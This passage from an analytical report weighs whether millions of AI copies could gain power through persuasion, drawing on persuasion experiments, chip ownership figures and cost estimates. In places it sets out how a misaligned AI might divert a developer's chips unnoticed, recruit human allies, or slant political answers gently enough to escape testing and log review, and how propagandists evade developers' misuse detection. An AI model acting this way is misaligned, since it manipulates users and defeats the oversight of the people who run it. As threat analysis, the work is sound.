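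The takeover arguments depend on more than this, either influence that lasts for years or allies who will take real risks. Researchers are only beginning to study persuasion over longer periods. *Talk2AI* (2026) presents a dataset in which people discussed the same topic with one of four models in each of four weeks. It notes that earlier studies often measured attitudes only once, right after a single exposure.

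Forming a bond may not take a special model. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 110 users of AI companions a new, generic chatbot. By the third week, they saw it much as they saw their own companions. But these people already liked talking to chatbots, and feeling close to a chatbot is different from taking political advice from it.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a larger trial in which 2,028 British adults were to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers controlled how relationship-seeking the model's replies were by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal activity. This takes almost no extra computing but requires access to the model's weights.

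There is better evidence on actions, but only small ones. In the last of the 2026 experiments against human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Some first talked to Claude Opus 4.6, and others to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the canvassers raised donations by about 7 pence and the AI by 21 pence. When the researchers offered participants a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither type of conversation had a detectable effect on donations.

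In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation with a frontier model raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. But the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most did not get the most signatures. Instructing the AI to supply facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst of eight for getting people to sign. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for the best strategy, which combined all the others.

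Writing more facts per reply may therefore do little to get people to act. The results were broadly similar across the models tested, but these were all frontier models, so we don't know whether a cheap one would do as well. Signing a petition also takes only a minute and carries little risk. Someone who secretly rents servers for an AI could lose their job or go to prison, and would probably have questions that a list of facts couldn't answer. The AI might have to keep a cover story consistent for months and notice when the person was losing their nerve.

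A stronger model might well be more persuasive. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models persuaded better in games where the persuader could choose what to reveal, and that models gained more when they could adapt over several rounds. But the listener was always another language model, so it's hard to know how far these results apply to people.

Even if recruitment requires the best model available, most of the conversations can use a cheaper one. In the petition experiments, the AI's effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so an AI recruiter's main task may be to find sympathizers. It could use Haiku 4.5 to talk to a million people for about $16,000. If one in a thousand seemed promising, it could then use Fable 5.2 to talk to those thousand people every day for a year, keeping a summary of earlier chats.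 This would cost about $65 per person, or $65,000 in total (own arithmetic, with an illustrative success rate).

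## Who could get the access and money to run them?

A million short conversations with a cheap model cost about $16,000, which many political groups, companies and criminals could afford. They would also need access to a model or chips, and whoever provides it may set limits, ask questions or cut them off.

The table compares four positions from which a persuader could run the conversations. The persuader might be a person, a government or a misaligned AI system.

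| Position | Compute within reach | Who pays | What sets the ceiling | Who would probably notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer using its own chips | Hundreds of thousands to nearly two million H100-equivalents | The developer | Its chips, and the other work they do | Staff who lose capacity |
| Assistant that people already use | Whatever already serves its users | Subscribers, business customers, investors | How many people use it, and for what | Users, outside researchers, the developer |
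| Customer buying access | As much as the account allows | The customer | Rate limits | The developer |
| Operator of an open-weight model | As many chips as it can rent | The operator | Chip supply and rental prices | The cloud company, which knows who pays |

### Who has the chips

A few companies own most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, and all five except Meta rent chips to other companies. The ownership data end in 2025, but Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) puts the five companies' capital spending at $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier, so their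 share probably hasn't fallen much.

The companies that train the best-known models mostly rent their computing power. OpenAI rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates how much computing power each leading developer uses, whoever owns it. The first column of figures below gives its median estimates for December 2025 with 90% intervals. The other two columns are this report's own calculations.

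| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | Share of the world's working chips | Conversations on 1% of its chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | 11% | 1.3 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | 10% | 1.2 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | 7% | 900,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | 6% | 800,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | 4% | 500,000 |

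The shares assume that 16 million H100-equivalents were running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) uses this figure as its main case, starting from about 20 million sold and allowing three months for installation. If installation took six months, only 12 million would have been running and OpenAI's share would be nearer 15%. Either way, the five developers together used roughly 40 to 50% of the compute that was running. Much of the rest ran recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and open-weight models.

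The last column uses the measured rate for Kimi K2.6, which works out to about 13,000 H100-equivalents for a million simultaneous conversations. Frontier models and older chips would support far fewer conversations.

These shares have probably grown during 2026. Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to roughly quadruple their computing power this year while the world's total tripled. If so, OpenAI would end the year with about 15% of the total, and the two companies' combined share would rise from 18% to 24% (own arithmetic). Spending figures also support this. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You finds that OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year.

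### A developer's own chips

In Karnofsky's scenario, the copies of an AI run on the hardware that trained them. A developer with that hardware could hold a million conversations at once using a small part of its chips, and no outside company would charge it for tokens or count its requests.

The spending would be noticeable, though. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, so 1% of its chips would cost about $500 million a year (own arithmetic). Those chips are also needed for other work. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but customers wanted more than it had, so it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices. A company that short of capacity has good reason to look for chips whose use nobody can account for.

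A misaligned system might find it easier to divert chips from research clusters than from those that serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, and that most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Experiments start and stop constantly, so one more job may not stand out. But the conversations have to reach people outside the company, and a research job that exchanges messages with a million strangers would look very odd to anyone who checked its network traffic.

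If the company's leaders ordered the campaign, staff could notice it but have no way to stop it except by leaking or resigning. The cloud company that owns the chips could switch them off. It would know how much capacity it had rented out, but presumably not what the model's messages contained.

### An assistant people already use

OpenAI serves around a billion users, who open the conversations themselves. If the model behind such an assistant were misaligned in the same way in every conversation, it could try to persuade users at that scale without stolen passwords or any extra chips or money. The developer already pays for the replies, and a slanted reply takes about as many tokens as a fair one.

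The earlier calculations of racks and prices therefore don't matter in this case. Suppose ChatGPT answers 4 billion messages a day, the level Epoch AI expected it to reach by September 2025, and 1% of them touch on politics. Those 40 million daily replies would equal 6.7 million of the six-turn conversations priced earlier. A customer would pay about $800,000 a day to run that many on Fable 5.2 (own arithmetic), while the misaligned assistant would pay nothing and would be talking to people who had asked for its view.

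The copies wouldn't have to coordinate either, though Karnofsky assumes the ones in his scenario do. If training accidentally put a bias into their shared weights, it would show up in every copy, even if the copies exchanged no messages and had no plan.

The assistant doesn't control the subject of its conversations. Someone who asks how long to boil an egg will notice a paragraph about trade policy. To stay unnoticed, the assistant would have to wait for relevant questions and then argue gently, which would probably move people less than the 13 or 14 points that openly argumentative chatbots achieved.

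The developer also has far more power over its own assistant than over a stranger's chatbot. It can test the model before release, search the logs afterwards, retrain it, and withdraw it from everyone at once. The sameness that makes the bias powerful also makes it easier to find, because any sample of conversations will contain it. If the model misbehaves in a fraction *f* of conversations, the chance of at least one example turning up in *n* of them is:

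1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If a model misbehaves in one conversation in a thousand (*f* = 0.001), 3,000 test conversations have a 95% chance of including at least one case. If it misbehaves in one in a million, the chance is 0.3% (own arithmetic). Testing is therefore good at catching a model that misbehaves with everybody but poor at catching one that does so only with, say, a few officials. Either model would be harder to catch if it could distinguish tests from real use, although logs of real conversations would still contain the behavior.

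A developer who finds an example also may not recognize it, because one slightly one-sided answer about taxes looks like any other. The bias shows up only across many answers. If a model that should be neutral favored one party in 52% of its answers instead of 50%, a sample of about 5,000 would reveal it four times out of five (own arithmetic, allowing a 5% rate of false alarms). A developer can easily collect that many answers, but thinking to check that particular question is harder.

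In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily, a well-known case of a fault reaching nearly everyone at once. OpenAI's pre-release tests had looked good, although some testers had felt something was slightly off. Users complained within days, and OpenAI withdrew the update in less than a week. I find the quick withdrawal somewhat reassuring, but OpenAI learned of the problem from users, and people notice flattery much sooner than a small political lean.

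Withdrawing a model is also expensive. Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $185 million a day (own arithmetic). A developer could usually keep most of its revenue by going back to an older model. If the older model had the same fault, though, the developer would have to act against its own interest on statistics that might be ambiguous. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that cloud companies also sell OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from their own machines, which the developer may not control. The copies of OpenAI's models that Microsoft hosts may use up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's own fleet. A developer would presumably need the cloud company's help to withdraw such copies.

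### Buying access

Customers who pay by the token don't need to know anything about chips. Developers limit how many requests and tokens each account can use per minute, but they usually raise the limit as a customer spends more.

Those limits would be a serious obstacle to a million *simultaneous* conversations. The persuader would send about 430,000 requests a minute and complete 103 million conversations a day. That would cost $12.5 million a day on Fable 5.2, nearly 7% of Anthropic's revenue, and $1.6 million a day on Haiku 4.5, a little under 1% (own arithmetic). Spending on either scale would make the persuader one of Anthropic's largest customers, so it would have to talk to the company's sales staff, and during a shortage Anthropic might not have the capacity to sell.

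A million conversations *in total*, spread evenly over 30 days, come to only about 320 open at any moment and two or three requests a second (own arithmetic), which is the traffic of a moderately busy customer-service bot. Rate limits would hardly restrict this traffic, so the developer would have to recognize the campaign by the content of its messages.

The persuader also needs a way to pay and a name to put on the account. A company or a government has both, but a misaligned AI would need a human ally or a cover identity to get them.

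### Renting chips for an open-weight model

No developer monitors the traffic of an operator who runs an open-weight model, and nobody can withdraw weights the operator has already downloaded. The operator loses little quality by choosing an open-weight model over a closed one. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months, a gap comparable to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

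The cost depends on chip rental prices. Epoch AI uses $1.50 to $2.50 per H100-equivalent hour for Anthropic in 2024, and by May 2026 rental prices had risen about 30% since the start of the year. If an operator paid $2 to $3 per H100-equivalent hour, one GB200 rack, which can hold about 13,700 conversations at the measured rate, would cost $360 to $550 an hour. It would complete a million conversations in 17 hours, for $6,000 to $9,000. Holding a million at once would take 73 racks and cost $630,000 to $950,000 a day (own arithmetic). These figures assume the chips are always in use, which would require a steady supply of people to talk to.

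Renting one rack looks easy, but renting 73 means competing with the biggest buyers in the industry. Anthropic agreed this year to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* reports that by September both companies were looking for existing sites of 20 to 30 megawatts, because their largest projects take years to build and smaller sites are good enough for answering users. A million conversations need about 9 megawatts, so a persuader at that scale would be looking for similar sites.

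Anyone trying to stop such an operator would have to start with the cloud company, which knows who pays the bill and can end the contract. To the company, though, a persuasion campaign may look much like any other chatbot. More than 70% of the world's AI compute is in the United States, according to Understanding AI, so American courts and regulators could reach most of the large suppliers, but not a government that already owned enough chips.

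### An older model of the propagandist's choice

In 2023 Micah Musser worked out when a propagandist would save money by using a language model. His summary for CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, compares three ways to produce a given number of short posts: people can write them all, use a model that an outside company runs, or use their own model.

Written out from his definitions, the costs are:

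people only: *n* × *w*/*L*

another company's model: (*n*/*p*) × (*w*/(α*L*) + *IC* + λ*P*)

own model: *FC* + (*n*/*p*) × (*w*/(α*L*) + *IC*).

Here *w* is the hourly wage and *L* is how many posts a person writes in an hour. A person reviews the model's posts α times as fast as they could write them. *IC* is the price of generating one post, and *p* is the share of posts good enough to use, so the propagandist must generate *n*/*p* posts to get *n* usable ones. The company notices misuse with probability λ per post, and each detection costs the propagandist *P*, for example in lost working hours. *FC* is the fixed cost of getting one's own model.

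Musser drew the uncertain values at random from plausible ranges 10,000 times. On average, the model paid for itself once 25% of its posts were usable. If generating a post costs almost nothing, the break-even share is the time needed to review a post divided by the time needed to write one, so the result implies that reviewing was about four times as fast as writing (own arithmetic). For a campaign of ten million posts, a model that produced usable posts 75% of the time saved over $3 million. A 10% chance of detection per post could cancel that saving if each detection led to an hour of extra work, but Musser thought a rate that high would be extremely hard to achieve. A detection rate of about 1% might be enough to make propagandists switch to an open model.

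The price of generating text has since fallen steeply. Fixed costs have fallen too, because propagandists can download a capable model and no longer have much reason to train one. Fewer outputs are unusable, at least when the model doesn't refuse. Musser pointed out that training a model to refuse such work lowers *p*, the share of usable outputs, just as making it less capable does.

The biggest saving comes from skipping human review. Musser's figures imply that a person's writing cost about 45 cents a post, while review cost about 15 cents per usable post, or $1.5 million for the ten million posts. These estimates are rough because they treat his averages as single values. Nobody has time to review messages in a live conversation, and the AI systems that beat the debaters managed without review. An operator who skips it has to accept the model's mistakes, which may not matter much to a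 propagandist.

A propagandist who uses a developer's model also risks losing access. A million six-turn conversations contain six million replies. If the developer detected misuse in 1% of them and each detection cost the propagandist an hour of work at $5, the penalties would total $300,000, compared with $16,000 for the tokens on Haiku 4.5 (own arithmetic, with an illustrative wage). The real penalty could be smaller or far larger, because a developer that closed one account might find the rest. Outsiders don't know the real detection rate, but even a fairly low one would make the open-weight model much cheaper, and switching to it now means giving up about four months of progress. Monitoring by developers may therefore affect which model a determined propagandist uses more than whether they run a campaign.

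### Operations that developers have caught

Developers' threat reports describe campaigns much smaller than these calculations allow. In April 2025 Anthropic reported that a commercial operation had used Claude to run more than 100 fake personas on Facebook and X for several political clients. Claude wrote comments and decided when each persona should comment, like or share. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the operation.

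OpenAI's June 2025 report covers several more operations. One, which OpenAI linked to Russia, produced German-language posts about that year's federal election. Its Telegram channel had 1,755 subscribers and its X account had about 27,000 followers. Another, probably from China, used ChatGPT to write posts, replies to its own posts, and a staff performance review. OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts used in both operations.

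A case from OpenAI's February 2026 report fits Musser's prediction about switching. A user connected with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. The user later asked it to help edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead with other tools. These status reports described a wider effort with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. OpenAI banned the user, but the effort presumably continued without ChatGPT.

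Reports like these cover only what a developer sees on its own service. An operation that ran an open-weight model from the start would appear in them only by accident, as this one nearly did. The reports are therefore weak evidence of how large the biggest campaigns are, but better evidence of what limited the ones that were caught. None of these operations seems to have run out of tokens, and the one that answered its own posts had too few real people engaging with it.

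## Would enough people take part?

Several of the influence operations that developers caught produced plenty of text but had few readers. In a 1992 book on public opinion, the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting or rejecting it. Experiments on AI persuasion have mostly measured the second step, because the researchers paid people to take part. Outside the laboratory, a persuader who has paid for inference still has to find people for the AI to talk to.

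The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that getting people to see a message usually matters more than making it persuasive. A message's total effect is the number of people who see it multiplied by its average effect on each of them. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. The AI systems that beat the debaters, for instance, were only about three times as persuasive as ordinary people.

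### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues, the Yale team whose chatbot wrote such short replies, tried to estimate the cost of both steps. They first compared the chatbot with the videos and ads that campaigns already use, in two experiments with 10,417 people in total.

In the first study, some participants talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower in-state tuition at state colleges. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case, which the researchers chose because it had worked well in earlier research. Compared with an unrelated video, the chatbot raised support by 0.36 points on a one-to-five index, and the teacher raised it by 0.35. Among the 3,412 participants who answered again five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. The chatbot posed as a human teacher in half of the AI conversations, but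 this made no difference.

The second experiment used a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and real campaign ads lasting 30 to 60 seconds. It covered immigration, transgender people's use of restrooms, and the minimum wage, on which the persuaders took the conservative side. Across the three issues, the chatbot and the ads won over almost exactly the same share of people, and the ads did slightly better on the five-point scale. A current model might well beat the ads, especially if it could write longer replies. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes a more recent study in *Nature*, in which short conversations with chatbots shifted voters' views more than political ads typically do.

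Chen and colleagues then tested how much it costs to get someone to talk to an AI. They spent $199.74 on Meta ads inviting people to chat with one. The ads reached 14,523 accounts and drew 650 clicks, but only 55 people typed anything to the chatbot. A second ad offered $1 for a conversation and reached 8,253 accounts. Of the 248 people who took the survey, 102 typed at least one message and 73 typed two or more. At least 66 people claimed the dollar without typing anything (own arithmetic). The third method was to recruit through Prolific, a website where people answer surveys for money.

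The researchers converted conversations to votes by assuming that each conversation raised support by five percentage points, about the effect that remained after five weeks in the first experiment. At that rate, persuading one voter takes twenty conversations on average. The table breaks down the cost. The shares are our own calculations, and the last row assumes the same five cents for inference.

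| How people were recruited | Recruiting one person | Inference | Total per persuaded voter | Inference as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta ad, no payment | $3.63 | $0.05 | $74 | 1.4% |
| Meta ad offering $1 | $2.59 | $0.05 | $53 | 1.9% |
| Prolific | $2.34 | $0.05 | $48 | 2.1% |

These figures come from a 2025 draft. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, the version published in 2026 puts the cost at $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Only about $1 of the cost pays for inference.

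Cheaper tokens would therefore save very little. At the prices worked out earlier, 20 conversations would cost about $2.40 on Fable 5.2 or 32 cents on Haiku 4.5 (own arithmetic). A model that changed twice as many minds would save far more, because it would halve the total cost of changing the same number of minds.

The comparison with traditional campaigning also favors the chatbot more than it appears to. People in a survey have to watch the video they are given, so Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of its effect would remain in an unskippable YouTube ad. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. The researchers used the lowest answer and the higher of two estimates of what ads cost, but assumed that the chatbot would keep its full effect. With the median answer, ads would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. If the chatbot also kept only 14%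 of its effect, it would cost between $340 and $530 per persuaded voter (own arithmetic). That discount is probably too large, because someone who types replies is at least paying attention.

The researchers presented the exercise as a way to set bounds and acknowledged that the chatbot's figure could be too optimistic. People who came through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than those on Prolific. Other campaigns have also done worse in the field than in surveys. AAAS's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust* describes a field experiment during the 2024 election in which a trust-building campaign did not raise conservative Texans' general confidence in elections, although similar messages had shown large effects in survey experiments.

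### Why ads are easier to scale

Although the chatbot was cheaper, Chen and colleagues concluded that ordinary methods are much easier to scale. People only have to stay on the page to see an ad, and YouTube estimated that a month-long campaign would reach 42 million people. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, and if all of them talked to the chatbot, that would yield 5,500 votes.

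Meta has a far larger audience, but fewer than one in a hundred people who saw the paid ad typed two messages. Showing the ad to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million such conversations and 57,000 votes. That is more than the 21,000 votes the researchers expected from a month of YouTube ads, so their conclusion favors ads more clearly than their numbers support. But the YouTube figure assumes the 1% discount, and with the experts' median of 14% it would be 294,000 (own arithmetic). The response on Meta may also have been unusually good because a university ran the ad.

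The 1.1 million conversations matter more to the "millions of copies" premise than the votes do. A single GB200 rack, which has 72 chips, could hold all the conversations in less than a day (own arithmetic, assuming 14 minutes each). An advertising campaign that reached half of American adults would therefore need one rack for less than a day.

### How people respond outside surveys

A growing number of American political campaigns use AI to text voters, and their results give some evidence from outside paid research. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) describes one of the largest efforts, in which the group Defend Our Courts sent messages supporting a liberal judge to more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. Other figures come from CBS News and NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political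 text messages using AI*. The table compares the campaigns' figures with those for the Yale team's ads. All rates except Parsi's were calculated for this report.

| Outreach | Number reached or texts sent | Conversations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale's Meta ad, no payment | 14,523 accounts | 55 | 0.4% |
| Yale's Meta ad offering $1 | 8,253 accounts | 102 | 1.2% |
| Defend Our Courts, Wisconsin | over 1.1 million voters | over 10,000 | 0.9% |
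| Vector Political, a Democratic firm | over 3 million texts | over 35,000 | 1.2% |
| Ace Parsi, candidate in West Virginia | 23,000 texts | about 400 | 1.7% |

The rates are surprisingly close, given how much the methods differ. They come mostly from vendors and campaigns, who have reason to make them look good. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told NPR that 5 to 10% of people respond, but he also said that 2.5 million texts led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about 1%. Some of the responses may be requests to stop texting, and some people probably received more than one text.

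Santalucia told CBS News that 10 to 20% of those who reply keep talking for at least an hour. That would be 3,500 to 7,000 people from three million texts (own arithmetic). One woman told the chatbot about coming to terms with her parents' racism, and said she had never shared the story with anyone. These numbers might be enough for a persuader looking for a few receptive people.

They don't come close to a million simultaneous conversations, though. The Wisconsin campaign had its 10,000 conversations in a little under three weeks, according to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*. If each lasted 14 minutes, about five were happening at once on average (own arithmetic).

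Some channels may do better than cold texts. In 2020, before today's language models, Mark Kelly's Senate campaign said its chatbot had engaged with more than 180,000 voters on Facebook Messenger in its first month (VentureBeat, *How Mark Kelly used conversational AI to help win a Senate seat*, 2020). The software worked through existing social media pages, so many of these voters may already have been following the campaign. "Engaged" could mean much less than a conversation.

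### What people think of being approached by an AI

A low response rate could mean that people dislike talking to machines about politics, or only that they ignore most messages. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, tested this with 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom. Participants named a political issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign that disagreed with them and wanted to contact them. In the description, the campaign would use either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and its aim was either to inform or to persuade.

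Replacing the human with an AI made almost no difference to people's willingness to take part. On a seven-point scale, it raised the average by 0.02 points in the US and lowered it by 0.03 in the UK, and neither change was statistically significant. Average willingness was 3.6 in the US and 3.8 in the UK, just below the middle of the scale.

People still thought worse of the AI on all five other measures. They rated its outreach about 0.6 points less acceptable in both countries, and rated the organization behind it about half a point lower. They also saw it as a greater threat to their freedom to decide, expected less good to come of it, and said they would be more likely to avoid future campaigns. An AI campaign might therefore get a normal response the first time and a worse one later, after annoying many people who never replied.

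Openly trying to persuade people raised the perceived threat to their freedom by 0.8 to 0.9 points, far more than using an AI did, and made British participants slightly less willing to take part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found no sign that people reacted especially badly to an AI that was trying to persuade, though they had expected this. In the UK, the combined effect of using an AI and openly trying to persuade was smaller than the sum of the two separate effects.

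Some people may prefer to talk to an AI. British participants who usually avoided political conversations reacted more favorably to the AI, relative to a human, than other participants did. The US results showed the same pattern, but it was not statistically significant. In both countries, people who saw AI as risky judged AI outreach more harshly.

These results measure only what participants said they would do after looking at a description for about 20 seconds. Their average willingness was 3.6 out of 7, and most people like them would presumably ignore a real text from a campaign. All participants were also told that the chatbot was an AI, which a covert persuader would not reveal. Knowing this may matter little once a conversation has started, since "Nicole" was no more persuasive than an openly artificial assistant. University of Chicago's *Response Adaptive Experiments* describes a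 study on Facebook Messenger in which conversations changed attitudes even when participants knew they were talking to a chatbot.

### The limit set by attention

However many chips an operator has, each conversation needs a person who is awake, reachable and willing to spend time on it. People can keep several chats open, but they read and answer only one at a time, so a second copy talking to the same person mostly waits. Little's law, which earlier linked replies to open conversations, also gives the number of copies that can be useful at once:

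open conversations = audience × share who take part × minutes per week ÷ 10,080.

The last number is the minutes in a week. The table applies the formula to an audience of 100 million people (own arithmetic).

| Share who take part | 14 minutes a week | 1 hour a week | 30 minutes a day | 1 hour a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,400 | 6,000 | 21,000 | 42,000 |
| 10% | 14,000 | 60,000 | 208,000 | 417,000 |
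| 50% | 69,000 | 298,000 | 1.0 million | 2.1 million |
| 100% | 139,000 | 595,000 | 2.1 million | 4.2 million |

The top left cell is closest to what campaigns have achieved by text, but it overstates participation because it assumes that the same 1% come back every week. That cell would need about a tenth of one GB200 rack. A million simultaneous conversations would require half the audience to talk for half an hour every day. Even the bottom right cell would need only about 300 racks, or 0.6% of the Blackwell racks sold by the end of 2025 (own arithmetic, for Kimi K2.6).

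These are averages over the whole week, including the hours when people are asleep. If everyone in the bottom right cell fitted their talking into the same three hours each evening, about 33 million conversations would be open at a time. The maximum is 100 million, with the whole audience talking at once. If all eight billion people in the world talked for an hour a day, spread evenly, 333 million conversations would be open, about half of what those Blackwell racks could hold at the measured rate (own arithmetic).

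By the same formula, keeping a million conversations open around the clock would take 168 million hours of people's time each week, or 720 million conversations of 14 minutes each. The tokens would cost about $12 million a week on Haiku 4.5 or $88 million on Fable 5.2. Recruiting people at Prolific's price would cost about $1.7 billion a week, assuming enough people were available. At the response rate of the Meta ad that offered $1, ads would have to reach 58 billion accounts every week, about seven times the world's population (own arithmetic).

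Copies of the AI could be useful without holding private conversations, by posting in public or playing several people in a thread that one person is reading. Chen and colleagues note that flooding social media might be more cost-effective than a chatbot. Reading time still limits how many of these posts each person sees, and posts meant for everyone don't need a separate copy of the AI for each reader.

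### When people start the conversation

An assistant that people already use has no recruitment costs. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, and some of those conversations are about politics, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out. These people are already receiving the assistant's messages, which is the first step in Zaller's model of how opinions change.

By the earlier estimate, ChatGPT might hold the equivalent of 6.7 million political conversations a day with users who don't have to be paid to take part. Recruiting people for that many conversations on Prolific would cost about $16 million a day, about 20 times the price of the tokens on Fable 5.2. Without recruitment costs, the Yale estimate of $48 to $75 per persuaded voter would fall to about $1 (own arithmetic).

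This is the strongest reason to doubt that exposure will protect people from AI persuasion. Chen and colleagues expected the risk to rise as more people used chatbots. But their five-point effect came from a chatbot that argued openly for one position, which an assistant couldn't do unnoticed.

People who start talking to an AI about politics often carry on for longer than they need to. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants a fixed fee and required only two turns, but the conversations averaged seven. By contrast, 59% of the people who clicked on the Yale team's paid ad never typed anything. Prolific users may be a poor guide to everyone else, because they have chosen to answer questions for money and are used to following instructions. Someone who asks an assistant a political question has at least shown some interest in the answer.

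People's attention is limited even when exposure is free. By the earlier estimate, ChatGPT had an average of about 4.3 million conversations open at once in June 2025. If 1% were about politics, that would be about 43,000 conversations (own arithmetic), and the assistant couldn't raise that number much without bringing up politics in conversations about other things.

Companions can get far more of a person's time. Someone who talks to one for half an hour a day spends as much time with it in a week as 15 conversations in the persuasion experiment took. If 10% of the audience in the table did this, about 208,000 conversations would be open at once. Chen and colleagues think chatbots will very likely become more persuasive as people come to trust them and form one-sided relationships with them. But users come for company and might leave if the companion kept returning to politics. A government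 that controlled which companions were available, as in Amodei's scenario, would have less reason to worry about losing users.

### How long the effects last

A persuader who needs lasting influence has to reach the same people again, because the effects fade. In the first Yale experiment, about 57% of the immediate effect remained after five weeks, and about the same share remained for the teacher's video (own arithmetic). In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42% remained after a month, and in the 2026 ones, about 15% remained after five to ten months (own arithmetic). The studies used different topics and models, so the percentages are only roughly comparable, but none found that most of the effect lasted for long.

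This fading also happens without AI. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (*Dynamic Persuasion*, 2025) ran three experiments with articles and video clips from partisan news outlets and found that the effect of a single short item could last about a week, which they considered surprisingly durable.

They had also hoped to find out whether the effects of repeated exposure accumulate. In the first experiment, which began with 7,393 people, participants could read an article about legalizing marijuana in each of two surveys a week apart. The researchers concluded that detecting a cumulative effect would take an unrealistic number of participants. In one earlier study they reviewed, a second exposure had a smaller additional effect than the first, and another suggested that repetition added nothing. We therefore don't know whether a tenth conversation with an AI would add much to the effect of the first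 nine.

Repetition can also backfire. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes a study in which 845 people repeatedly saw messages about climate change. Repetition increased support for action among people who trusted scientists, but those already inclined to distrust scientific authority found the messages increasingly tiring and became less likely to support action. A persuader who keeps returning to opponents might therefore make them more opposed, while gaining enthusiasm among people who already agree.

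If a monthly conversation were enough to keep the effect going, reaching all 100 million people would take 1.2 billion conversations a year, with only about 32,000 open at a time on average. The tokens would cost about $146 million on Fable 5.2, and recruitment at Prolific's price would cost $2.8 billion (own arithmetic). An assistant whose users come back every day would avoid the recruitment cost, so the fading of the effect is a much smaller obstacle for it than for a campaign that has to pay for each contact.

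### Competing for the same hours

Hackenburg and colleagues note that rival campaigners often target the same audiences, and Baum and colleagues cite evidence that opposing arguments can cancel each other out. If both sides use equally persuasive models and reach the same voters, they may spend a great deal and change opinion very little. The experiments rarely test this, because participants usually hear from only one side.

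The number of AI campaigners is already growing. Convos, the company behind the Wisconsin chatbot, worked with about ten campaigns in 2025 and aimed for more than 100 in 2026, according to NPR. One woman in Cleveland told NPR that she got up to five political texts a day and was "super, super annoyed" by them. Someone who got five a day and answered 1% of them would reply about once every three weeks (own arithmetic), and each additional sender would compete for that reply. Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, a group that helps Democrats with digital marketing, told NPR that political texting worked until campaigns overused it.

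Chen and colleagues note that advertising prices also tend to rise before an election because campaigns bid against each other. Google's figures put a thousand views of an unskippable YouTube ad at $2.70 to $8.10, but campaign professionals told the Yale team that they paid about $50 during the 2024 election. If cheap AI made every conversation more valuable to campaigns, they would probably bid more for people's attention, and some of the money they saved on human persuaders would go to the companies selling the ads.

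## Would millions of conversations add up to power?

Even if an AI finds enough listeners, it still has to get something useful from them. Karnofsky compares a population of AI copies to armies and workforces, which makes sense only if a larger population can do proportionately more.

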